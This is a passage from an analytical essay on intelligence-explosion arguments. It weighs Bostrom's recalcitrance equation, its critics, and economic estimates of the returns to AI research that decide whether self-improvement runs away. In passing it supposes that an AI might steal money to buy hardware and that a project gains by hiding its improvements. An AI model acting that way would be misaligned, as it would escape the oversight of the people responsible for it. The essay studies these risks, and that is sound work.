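*Why AI may not foom*, a forum post that uses the same kind of equation, emphasises how much depends on that constant. Suppose takeoff requires a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. The same equation then gives a slow takeoff of fifty years if each doubling takes five years, a moderate one of ten weeks if each takes a week, and a fast one of ten hours if each takes an hour.

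In the other case, recalcitrance falls. Bostrom supposes that people supply a constant effort, c, and that the machine's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly as Moore's law and better software have achieved together. If the same effort keeps producing doublings at regular intervals, each unit of improvement must cost less than the last. This makes recalcitrance proportional to 1/I, so that dI/dt = cI, and growth is still only exponential. Then the machine adds its own effort, I, and the equation becomes

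dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover I equals c, so total effort is twice the outside effort. Bostrom calculates that the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and that capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The 17.9 figure is slightly early, because the formula gives about 260-fold growth at that point and a thousandfold at 17.97 months. The table applies the same formula to the doublings on either side of the crossover, with outside effort set at 1.

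| Machine's capacity | Its share of all effort at the start | Months to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 11% | 15.3 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 20% | 13.3 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 33% | 10.5 |
| 1 to 2 (after crossover) | 50% | 7.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 67% | 4.7 |
| 4 to 8 | 80% | 2.7 |
| 8 to 16 | 89% | 1.5 |

Growth speeds up well before the crossover, and the curve doesn't change abruptly when the machine's share of the optimization power passes a half. The 18 months between crossover and infinity come from the doubling time Bostrom assumed, because the two are always equal in this formula. If the machine's intelligence had been doubling every ten years, the interval would be ten years. Bostrom's 18-month example is a moderate takeoff by his own definition, even though it ends in a singularity.

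The singularity also requires continuous improvement, an assumption that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* disputes. Suppose the machine can use its improvements only at the end of each month. Its capacity then grows about 12-fold in the 18 months after the crossover and a thousandfold in 23 months. If it can use them only every six months, its capacity grows fourfold in 18 months and a thousandfold in 42 months. Capacity never becomes infinite in either case, but people would have only a few extra months or years to prepare.

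Bostrom says both cases are "intended for illustration only". He does claim that feedback around the crossover strongly tends to make takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. His view of how fast it would be depends on his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance and rising effort.

### Why he expected low recalcitrance

Bostrom expects high recalcitrance on most routes to superintelligence that don't involve machines. Better diet and public health have steeply diminishing returns, because rich countries have already eliminated the worst deficiencies. Progress through drugs and genetic selection might become easier for a while and then harder, and genetic changes have no effect until the children grow up. People put enormous effort into reforming organisations, but humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of per cent a year.

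Bostrom thinks that recalcitrance might drop sharply once a machine reaches the human level. The clearest example is brain emulation. Making the first emulation requires a huge advance in scanning, possibly with hundreds of machines working in parallel. Improving an existing emulation is mainly a software problem, and programmers could add neurons to one area and see what happened. This gives a reason to expect the difficulty to change at that point, since the work before and after is of different kinds. Bostrom adds that recalcitrance would probably rise again once programmers had found the easy improvements.

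For other kinds of AI, Bostrom mostly describes ways recalcitrance could be low. Programmers might lack one last insight for years, and when they found it, the AI might jump from below human level to far above it. Or an AI might contain a specialised part and a general-purpose part, and use whichever gives the better answer. Suppose the specialised part scores 50, while the general-purpose part starts at 10 and gains 10 points a month. The AI's overall score stays at 50 for four months and then rises by 10 points a month, even though the programmers are working no harder.

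Bostrom also borrows a point from Yudkowsky about how people judge intelligence. The distance between a village idiot and Einstein looks enormous to us, and everything below the idiot looks dumb. On a scale that included mice and chimpanzees, the two men would be almost next to each other. An AI that had improved steadily past the mouse and the chimpanzee might therefore seem to have made no progress, and then pass both men within a month.

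Besides better algorithms, a system can improve by gaining what Bostrom calls content, meaning stored knowledge and skills. He imagines an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads as fast as TextRunner, a program of the time that processed 500 million web pages. Within a few weeks it would have read the whole Library of Congress. If this much unread material is available when AI reaches the human level, there is a *content overhang*.

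A *hardware overhang* exists if, when someone first writes human-level software, there is already enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. Bostrom estimates that a project whose AI ran on one personal computer could expand its computing power by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. Custom chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred. More hardware lets a mind run faster or in more copies, but he is less sure that it makes the mind better.

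The hardware argument is the most general of these, because anyone can copy software and buy computers. It still depends on how much hardware the first human-level AI needs, and Bostrom grants that a program that already fills a supercomputer would be very expensive to expand. The examples of the last missing insight and the fast reader illustrate AIs for which takeoff would be fast, but they give no evidence that real AIs will be like them. Bostrom himself concludes only that the recalcitrance of algorithms could be low and is hard to predict.

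### Why he expected effort to rise

Bostrom doesn't need recalcitrance to fall. If effort grows quickly enough, takeoff can be fast even when recalcitrance is constant or rises moderately.

Bostrom expects effort to grow in two phases. Before the crossover, a machine that has reached the human level attracts money, researchers and computing power, perhaps very suddenly if its success surprises the world. After the crossover, every gain in the machine's ability adds proportionately to the effort going into the next. He assumes no one has found recalcitrance to be so high that investing would be pointless.

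The prediction about investment has held up well, since companies have invested heavily in AI as it has become more capable. This doesn't establish that a crossover is close, however, because more outside effort raises not only the total but also the level that the machine's own effort has to exceed.

Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely but that he can't exclude a slow one, and he doesn't give probabilities. In an endnote, he describes attempts to use economic growth theory for the same purpose as a source of potentially useful concepts but doubts that they can deliver authoritative forecasts, and both judgments also fit his own equation.

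### Is the equation more than a definition?

In *Superintelligence 6*, written for her online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) broke the chapter's argument into ten steps and marked the equation "true by definition". Bostrom's text supports this reading, since he writes that we can calculate a system's recalcitrance if we know how much effort goes into it and how fast it improves. Whatever happens, some value of recalcitrance will satisfy the equation.

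Ohm's law has the same form, with current equal to voltage divided by resistance. If resistance is only a name for voltage divided by current, the formula is true by definition and predicts nothing. It is useful because the resistance of a metal wire hardly changes with the voltage, so measuring it at one voltage lets us predict the current at another. Bostrom's equation would become a law in the same way if someone measured effort and improvement separately and found that recalcitrance followed a regular curve. Until then, as he says, the expression is "merely qualitative".

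Grace looked for evidence about how effort affects progress in renewable energy, where government funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis. She found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and the measures of progress she examined, some of which she called "shockingly straight". A defender of the equation could say that recalcitrance had risen and fallen in step with the funding. The definition of recalcitrance allows this, although it would be a remarkable coincidence.

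*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, cites Grace's finding as a reason to doubt that more effort brings much faster progress. The finding is weak evidence, because Grace examined only one technology and says she looked no further. Government funding is also only part of the total effort, and research can take many years to affect prices.

Even with good data, the division between effort and difficulty depends partly on how we count effort. If a project replaces average engineers with brilliant ones and progress doubles, optimization power has doubled if we count the engineers' quality, but recalcitrance has halved if we count only their number. The division also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, I. In Bostrom's case with regular doublings, recalcitrance falls as 1/I if I is computing power, but it is constant if I is the number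 of doublings so far.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) objects that there may be no single quantity for the equation to describe. If intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, an AI has to improve each of them in the right balance, and the growth rate of "intelligence" has no clear meaning. A reader replied that an AI could improve several variables at once. Bostrom has a more direct answer in an endnote, where he says that the ability that matters most here is the ability to do design work on oneself. That gives the equation a definite quantity but, like Chalmers's distinction between G and H, leaves open how far other abilities would rise with it.

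*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a later model, separates the terms more carefully. It has separate terms for the basic productivity of research, how much harder improvement becomes as capability rises, and the delayed effect of AI on research. Small gains amplify themselves only if a measure of that feedback exceeds 1. More researchers, money or computing power can speed up progress without changing whether the measure exceeds 1, so rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI is driving its own improvement. In Bostrom's terms, we can't tell from a high O how much of it is O(system).

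### Grace's case that the argument was weak

Grace judged the chapter's case for a faster takeoff to be "weak", though she didn't claim that its conclusion was false. She objected most to the overhangs. She asked why an AI that can read extremely fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to the human level, and why the project would not already have bought extra hardware if it was cheap and helpful. She expected developers to use every source of improvement they could get, and she pointed out that each overhang can be used up only once.

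One reader replied that an AI below some threshold might be unable to read at all, so the whole library would become available to it at once when it crossed that threshold. The same reader saw that this leaves the sudden jump in reading ability to be explained. Another reply was that a human-level AI might earn or steal the money for more computers. This would matter for a project run by a few people in a basement, but much less for one that a government already funds generously. Another reader argued that speed and memory could make up for an AI's poor reasoning until it matched people overall, so it would be well ahead by the time its reasoning alone matched ours.

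Events have supported Grace's view on content. Language models read a large part of the public web during training, while they were still far below the human level at most work. She was only partly right about hardware. Developers did use as much computing power as they could afford, but training a model takes far more of it than running one copy, so the same computers can run a great many copies when training ends. Even the richest project has this form of overhang.

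She also thought Bostrom's examples didn't show that improving algorithms would be easy. In the AI with two parts, the general part improves at the same pace throughout, but the overall score doesn't reflect this at first. The comparison of the village idiot with Einstein is also about progress that people fail to notice. So both examples are about low recalcitrance that looks high. This seems right, although a takeoff that surprised everyone for this reason would leave them just as little time to respond. She thought cases of a last missing insight rarely happen on a large scale, and that one could say the same of any project.

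That leaves rising effort, where Grace found the argument too vague. Many projects attract more effort without ever supplying as much of their own inputs as the rest of the world does. She wanted to know how much the effort would grow and where the crossover lay, but the chapter gives neither figure.

She used Google to show how far away a crossover can be. If the company made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spent 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. If Google also organised its employees' thoughts, arranged their meals and drove their cars, a 10 per cent improvement in everything might make them almost 10 per cent more productive. In her view, Google would then have reached the crossover.

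Grace also compared two projects that start at a tenth of the size of the world and grow equally fast at first. One supplies all its own inputs, and the other depends mostly on the world. With Bostrom's second equation and his 18-month trend, the self-reliant project reaches its singularity in about 24 months and the other in about 62. The self-reliant project is faster because each gain increases its whole effort and not just a small part of it. Forecasting takeoff speed therefore requires knowing how much of its own improvement an AI supplies at the start, as well as how fast it is improving.

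Hanson raised the same difficulty in his reply to the book, but focused on O(world). He argued that one project could hardly outgrow a world that is also trying to innovate. Bostrom could have answered both objections with an example of an AI that did most of its developers' work, but none existed in 2014.

### What happens if recalcitrance rises?

Ben Hoffman's blog post *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* extends Bostrom's two cases to a general rule. It assumes that the machine does all the work and that its effort is proportional to its intelligence. Constant recalcitrance then gives exponential growth, and falling recalcitrance gives a singularity. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the rising effort and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance rises more slowly, growth is between linear and exponential. This is the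 power law with the exponent split into two parts, one for effort and one for recalcitrance.

The table shows how this affects the length of a takeoff. In every row, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, as in Bostrom's example, and takeoff requires ten doublings.

| Recalcitrance each time intelligence doubles | Shape of growth | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| doubles | straight line | 639 years |
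| rises 41% | between straight line and exponential | 47 years |
| stays the same | exponential | 6.3 years |
| falls 29% | singularity | 2.1 years |
| halves | singularity | 15 months |

Bostrom writes that the feedback produces explosive growth for a fairly wide range of recalcitrance curves. The table supports him if recalcitrance rises only slightly, since a rise of 7 per cent with each doubling lengthens the takeoff from about six years to nine. If the rise is 41 per cent, the takeoff is slow by his definition, even though the machine does all the work of improving itself. None of the rows shows a fast takeoff, which would need a much shorter first doubling. With constant recalcitrance, ten doublings fit into a week only if each takes about 17 hours.

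Bostrom derives the bottom row from Moore's law by assuming that effort was constant. He concedes in an endnote that the chip industry's staff and investment also grew, so Moore's law alone overstates the improvement per unit of input. He suggests that 18 months is more plausible if one adds software gains.

Hoffman doubts that this saves the claim that recalcitrance falls. He cites Wright's law, by which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. He also cites a 2013 comparison of industries by Nagy and colleagues, which found that production doubled in less time than costs took to halve. Suppose performance per dollar doubles only when total production quadruples. Going from a performance of 1 to 2 then takes 3 units of production, and going from 2 to 4 takes 12. Each unit of improvement takes twice as much production as before, as in the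 top row of the table. Hoffman calls the evidence ambiguous because progress elsewhere in the economy also lowers costs. Production is also only a rough stand-in for research effort.

Brundage quotes a more general reason to expect recalcitrance to rise, from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio's informed guess was that AI might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence may face as well. This could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent, though their brains are bigger than ours. Computers might then become as smart as people but no smarter, with quick access to far more knowledge. The whale example is weak evidence for this, because whale brains also differ from ours in design, and Bostrom can reply that a machine could change its design as well as its size.

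Hoffman also asks whether an AI should spend its effort on improving itself or on earning money to buy hardware. In his model, intelligence depends on S^α × H^β, where S is software, H is hardware, and α and β measure how much each contributes. The AI does best by spending a share α/(α + β) of its effort on software, which is half if the two contribute equally. This share stays the same if hardware gets steadily cheaper or the AI's wages steadily rise.

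If intelligence equals S^α × H^β, where S is software and H is hardware, it grows exponentially when α + β is 1 and reaches a singularity when the sum is greater. With α and β both at 0.6, neither software nor hardware could sustain exponential growth alone, but improving both leads to a singularity. With both at 0.4, even the best policy gives slower than exponential growth. The model also bears on who benefits, because an AI that buys most of its improvements depends on the rest of the economy, and its rivals can buy the same things. A project pulls far ahead only if it makes the most important improvements itself and keeps them secret.

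### Can a machine improve its predictions by changing itself?

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall tried to establish recalcitrance for one ability, prediction. He chose it because it is useful for almost any goal and statisticians understand it well. He argued that if a machine can't easily make itself better at predicting, it can't start an intelligence explosion by changing its own program.

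He models the machine as a reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, observes some data, and shifts its belief towards the hypotheses that made those data more likely. Such a machine can predict better in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
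- It can start from a better prior, but without data it has no way of telling which prior is better.
- It can get better data, and here Benthall sees no upper limit, but it has to get them from the world outside.

He concludes that self-modification alone soon stops producing improvements, and that a machine would then need more hardware and data. If those become harder to find as it improves, recalcitrance rises. In his equation, effort and recalcitrance both increase linearly with intelligence, so the growth rate levels off and there is no explosion. He adds that the argument isn't decisive, and recommends that people worried about AI watch who controls data.

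Benthall wrongly claims that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discusses it for diet, drugs, genes and emulations, and says that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately. Benthall's levelling-off also depends on his assumption that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Even if a machine's intelligence grows only linearly, it can reach superintelligence quickly if the rate is high enough.

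The limits Benthall lists are real, but he doesn't estimate how far away they are. They can be distant, as chess shows. The rules contain all the data a player needs, and a perfect calculation would give the best move in every position. By his reasoning, a chess program can gain only accuracy and speed, yet better algorithms made programs stronger for decades, and no program has come close to calculating the whole game. Perfect Bayesian reasoning is just as far out of reach for most real problems, so a machine could improve enormously before it reached that limit.

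Existing data can also yield more than people have found in them, as AlphaFold showed. And Bostrom never required a machine to improve by rewriting its software alone, since extra hardware is one of his main reasons for expecting a quick takeoff. Benthall's argument is stronger where nobody has yet collected the data. A machine can't determine whether a drug is safe in the long run by reanalyzing past trials, and a new trial takes as long as the effects take to appear.

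## Do improvements become harder to find too quickly to sustain the loop?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises a more general doubt than Benthall, whose argument covers only prediction. He argues that research of every kind gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries, and he sees no reason for AI research to be an exception. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies only that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind.

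### Thorstad's case

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface are caught first, and the rest are deeper and warier, so the time between catches grows from minutes to days or weeks. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

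Chip improvements became harder to find even as density doubled regularly for decades under Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the industry kept up this pace by hiring more researchers. Doubling the density on schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The study found the same pattern in every area it covered, with research effort rising steeply and research productivity falling.

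One cause of this decline is that human scientists must master more and more existing knowledge before they can add to it. AI systems doing research might escape this. Thorstad accepts the point but thinks that easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, regardless of who is working on it. He argues that even a mild decline in productivity would become very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

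Thorstad also doubts that better hardware makes machines proportionately more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues' finding that exponential increases in computing power bring linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in those fifty years. Thorstad invites anyone who thinks it is proportional to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially.

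Finally, he warns against extending a steep curve. A 1960 paper fitted a hyperbola to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations later projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation, and that it comes from the birth of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, when diminishing returns would be least visible. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. It is also not obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, since his designs are evidence that it was large.

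These objections leave the proportionality thesis with almost no support from Chalmers's example, but they don't show that the thesis is false. Thorstad relies on the general record of research to argue that it is.

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. Some describe likely improvements, such as tidying up a brain emulation or letting an AI read the Library of Congress, but give no reason to think the gains would be large enough. People already have that library, he points out, and it has helped them only to a limited extent. Others, such as the possibility that AI lacks only one last insight, restate the hope of an explosion without adding evidence for it. The third group consists of Bostrom's appeal to Moore's law. Thorstad thinks Bostrom misreads history here, because the effort put into improving chips grew 18-fold rather than staying constant.

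The 18-fold rise in research is less damaging to the loop than it sounds. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If the research behind each doubling rose 18-fold over that period, each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. In Yudkowsky's example of researchers running on the chips they design, this puts *d* at about 1.14, far below the value of 2 at which the doublings stop speeding up. After ten doublings, the next would take 3.8 times as much research as the first, but the workforce would be a thousand times as large. Thorstad counts compounding against the loop, but it works in the loop's favour here, although the example leaves out the time needed to build factories.

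The same figures show falling recalcitrance if it is measured as research effort per transistor. Each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the last for only 14 per cent more research, so the effort per transistor fell by about 43 per cent each time. Bostrom had assumed that it halved. Thorstad describes the same record as rising recalcitrance, and he is right if each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount to a machine's intelligence. His argument against Bostrom therefore depends more on the weak link between hardware and intelligence than on the falling productivity of research.

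A measure of the kind he asked for now exists for that link. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long a skilled person takes on each of a set of software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about sevenfold growth a year. By the estimates it uses, training compute and better algorithms together grew about 16-fold a year. Task length therefore grew less than proportionally to these inputs, as Thorstad would expect, but it grew exponentially rather than linearly.

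He also requires faster growth than Chalmers did. Exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, he writes, since even doubling every two years would take twenty years to multiply intelligence a thousandfold. Chalmers would have counted that as fast enough, because by "soon after" he means within decades.

### Harder ideas but more researchers

In a self-improvement loop, each discovery adds to the labour available for finding the next one, whereas the number of people fishing in Thorstad's pond doesn't depend on the catch. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this feedback with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of computers. After two papers, an AI needs half as much computing power to run, so the same computers can run two.

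Suppose the second doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two AIs write the six papers in three months, and four AIs write the 18 in four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50 per cent longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. Now suppose the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. The second doubling then takes 1.5 months and the third a little over one month. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

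Ideas get harder to find in both cases. As in the chip example, the outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before. This is the best reply to Thorstad, because everything he says about the pond can be true without settling whether the loop continues. It also makes the disagreement measurable.

### The economists' model

Economists describe the production of ideas with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

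dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is usually at most 1, allows for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If labour stays the same, each doubling of technology therefore divides the growth rate by 2^β.

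In Jones's economy, L is people, and technology keeps growing exponentially only if their number does too. To describe AI research, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* follows recent economists in letting A stand for the efficiency of AI, meaning the amount of research labour that one unit of computing power supplies. If C is the total computing power and AI does all the research, then

L = C × A

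and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, this is the power law from the earlier sections, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises and efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

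Researchers use the letter r for two numbers in this model. Most economists use it for the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both numbers equal 1 at the threshold, so the difference is easy to miss. The table gives both for the two cases above, in which λ is 1.

| Case | Work for each doubling | Time for each doubling | β | λ/β | 1 + λ − β |
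|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | triples | rises 50% | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Runaway | rises 50% | falls 25% | 0.58 | 1.71 | 1.42 |

For the top row, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last. Misreading the 0.42 in that row as a ratio would give 2.6 times. In the rest of this section, r means the ratio λ/β.

The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the one before. With λ at 0.2 and β at 0.1, r is again 2, but each doubling takes only 7 per cent less time. Eth and Davidson set λ to 1 in their growth curves, which leaves out this effect, and acknowledge that a lower value would bring all the curves closer to steady exponential growth.

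### Estimates of the returns

Past growth rates give a simple estimate of r. If research labour and technology have both grown exponentially for a long time, then L^λ must have grown exactly as fast as A^β, or the growth rate of technology would have changed. r is then the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of labour. For Moore's law, the number of researchers grew 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7 per cent a year, and chip density grew at about 35 per cent a year, so r is about 5.

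Returns to research are much lower in the American economy as a whole than in chip design. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate is that β is about 3.1 if λ is 1, which makes r about 0.32. Each doubling of productivity would then take between eight and nine times as much research as the last, and a loop with such returns would slow drastically almost at once. Whether AI research can sustain itself depends on whether its returns are closer to those in chip design or those in the whole economy.

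In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tested how reliable such figures are. They fitted a version of Jones's equation with random noise to Bloom and colleagues' data for the United States from 1948 to 2014, and obtained a similar ratio of about 0.25. But the number of researchers and productivity had risen almost together, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. They could not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. They conclude that anyone who believes more research raised American productivity has to believe it for other reasons.

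Erdil and colleagues suspect that the usual measure of research effort, spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of graduates, doesn't capture the work that raises productivity. This is a serious criticism of the measurements, but it gives little reason to think research is useless.

Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured output by estimating, from the program's ratings, how much less computing power each new version needed to play at a given strength. They measured input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, its main shared testing platform. Efficiency had grown by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the simple method gave an r of 2.4, well above the threshold. When they fitted the full equation to 255 observations between 2013 and 2024, they got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The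 simple method had overestimated the returns almost threefold because neither series had grown steadily enough for it to work.

Even the careful estimate can't exclude an r of 1. People may also run more tests when a new approach looks promising, in which case progress causes effort as well as the reverse. And the number of tests is a better measure of experimentation than of how hard people thought.

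For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. They started with 90 per cent of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and used Bayes' rule to narrow that range. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) later added an estimate for language models. The ranges in the table cover 95 per cent of the probability for chess and 90 per cent for these four fields. The range for language models is the one that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes.

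| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The highest figure has the weakest basis. To get its rate of progress, Erdil and colleagues combined the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law with a remark in another paper that better algorithms for satisfiability had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The figure for reinforcement learning measures how much practice a program needs, not how much computing power it uses.

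Eth and Davidson draw on several of these estimates for their best guess that r is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. They make two upward adjustments. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning or giving a model tools, might up to double r. New abilities, as opposed to cheaper versions of old ones, might plausibly double it again. Adjusting upward is reasonable in both cases, but the sizes are guesses, and they make a large difference because the unadjusted figures are so close to 1. Ho and Whitfill are more cautious. They find a software intelligence explosion hard to rule out, but they consider the measures of both effort and progress very imperfect and want to replace them with experiments.

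Returns measured today may also not last. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, since a fixed stock of computers can do only so much, but they see no reason for the limit to be just above human level. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, and that the largest training runs of early 2025 used nearly a hundred times as many. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore need far less computation to train than those systems did.

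Software could still improve a lot even if r were below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r were 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### More labour or greater intelligence?

Ord calls the growth in a model where A is efficiency a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AIs become cheaper to run, and so more numerous, but no cleverer. It resembles Hanson's economy of emulations more than Good's series of better and better designers. Ord regards it as a sort of lower bound, because AIs could also put some effort into becoming more intelligent, and presumably would if that were more productive.

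Eth and Davidson measure gains in intelligence by the gains in efficiency that would have the same effect. If a new ability raises AI's research output as much as a doubling of efficiency would, they count it as a doubling of software. This keeps the equation simple, but it assumes that enough weaker researchers can always replace a better one.

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, rejects that assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). The assumption implies, he writes, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model divides research into many tasks and distinguishes capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

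The tasks complement one another, so people become a bottleneck if AI can do only some of them. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour would multiply research output at most about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 per cent. Greater efficiency alone therefore can't sustain an explosion. Greater capability alone can't either, because if AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more work, and total output can never exceed what the people and the AIs supply together.

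Each quantity has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the continuous growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year (a 2.5-fold increase), by that of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year (a 2.4-fold increase). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

For capability, he starts from METR's measurements. He estimates that software accounts for 46 per cent of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do, and that each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people. This gives a return of 3.45. The 60 per cent figure assumes that long tasks become rarer at a regular rate, and he estimated that rate from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours.

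Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. The 95 per cent interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. In 49 per cent of the simulations, both returns were above the threshold of 1. In another 37 per cent, only capability returns were above it, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

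Separating efficiency from capability is an advance, because it gives a reason why cheap labour might not be enough. The numbers are more fragile, because the two growth rates in Tadepalli's efficiency return cover different periods. Part of the evidence on efficiency goes back to 2012, while the staff figures mostly start in late 2022. He also divides one rate by the other, the method that went wrong for Stockfish. An error a fraction of the size of the Stockfish one would be enough to move 1.07 to either side of the threshold.

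The model also leaves out much of what Good had in mind. Its measure of capability can rise only until AI does everything people do. An AI better than any human at choosing research directions would count as more efficient at that task, as if many average researchers could match it. Tadepalli acknowledges that this excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

### Fast progress and unknown returns

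Software has been improving very fast, by recent estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

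This is good evidence that software can improve quickly without ever larger training runs, but we can't estimate r from it without also knowing how much research effort grew. If efficiency improves sixfold a year while effort grows 2.4-fold, the simple method gives an r of about 2. If effort grows tenfold instead, it gives an r of less than 0.8.

The number of employees at a company is a poor measure of that effort, because researchers also use computing power for experiments, and computing power has grown faster than staff numbers. When Tadepalli allows for this, the growth rate of research inputs rises from 0.86 to 1.15, which would lower his efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. AI systems also do part of the research now, so the total work rises faster than staff numbers. Dividing progress by staff growth therefore overestimates r, and the error will grow as the loop gets under way.

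The measures of progress also disagree. Tadepalli combined four, three of which put efficiency growth between 0.92 and 1.17 a year. The fourth comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that save more computing power in larger training runs. Only the remaining factor of 2.6, or growth of 0.09 a year, was independent of scale. That figure alone would imply an efficiency return of about 0.1.

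This is probably too pessimistic, because a company that already has enormous computers keeps the benefit of the methods that work best on them, and may find more. But some past gains that look like better algorithms came from running existing algorithms on more hardware, and those gains would stop if the hardware stopped growing.

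## Could computing power, experiments or waiting time hold back the loop?

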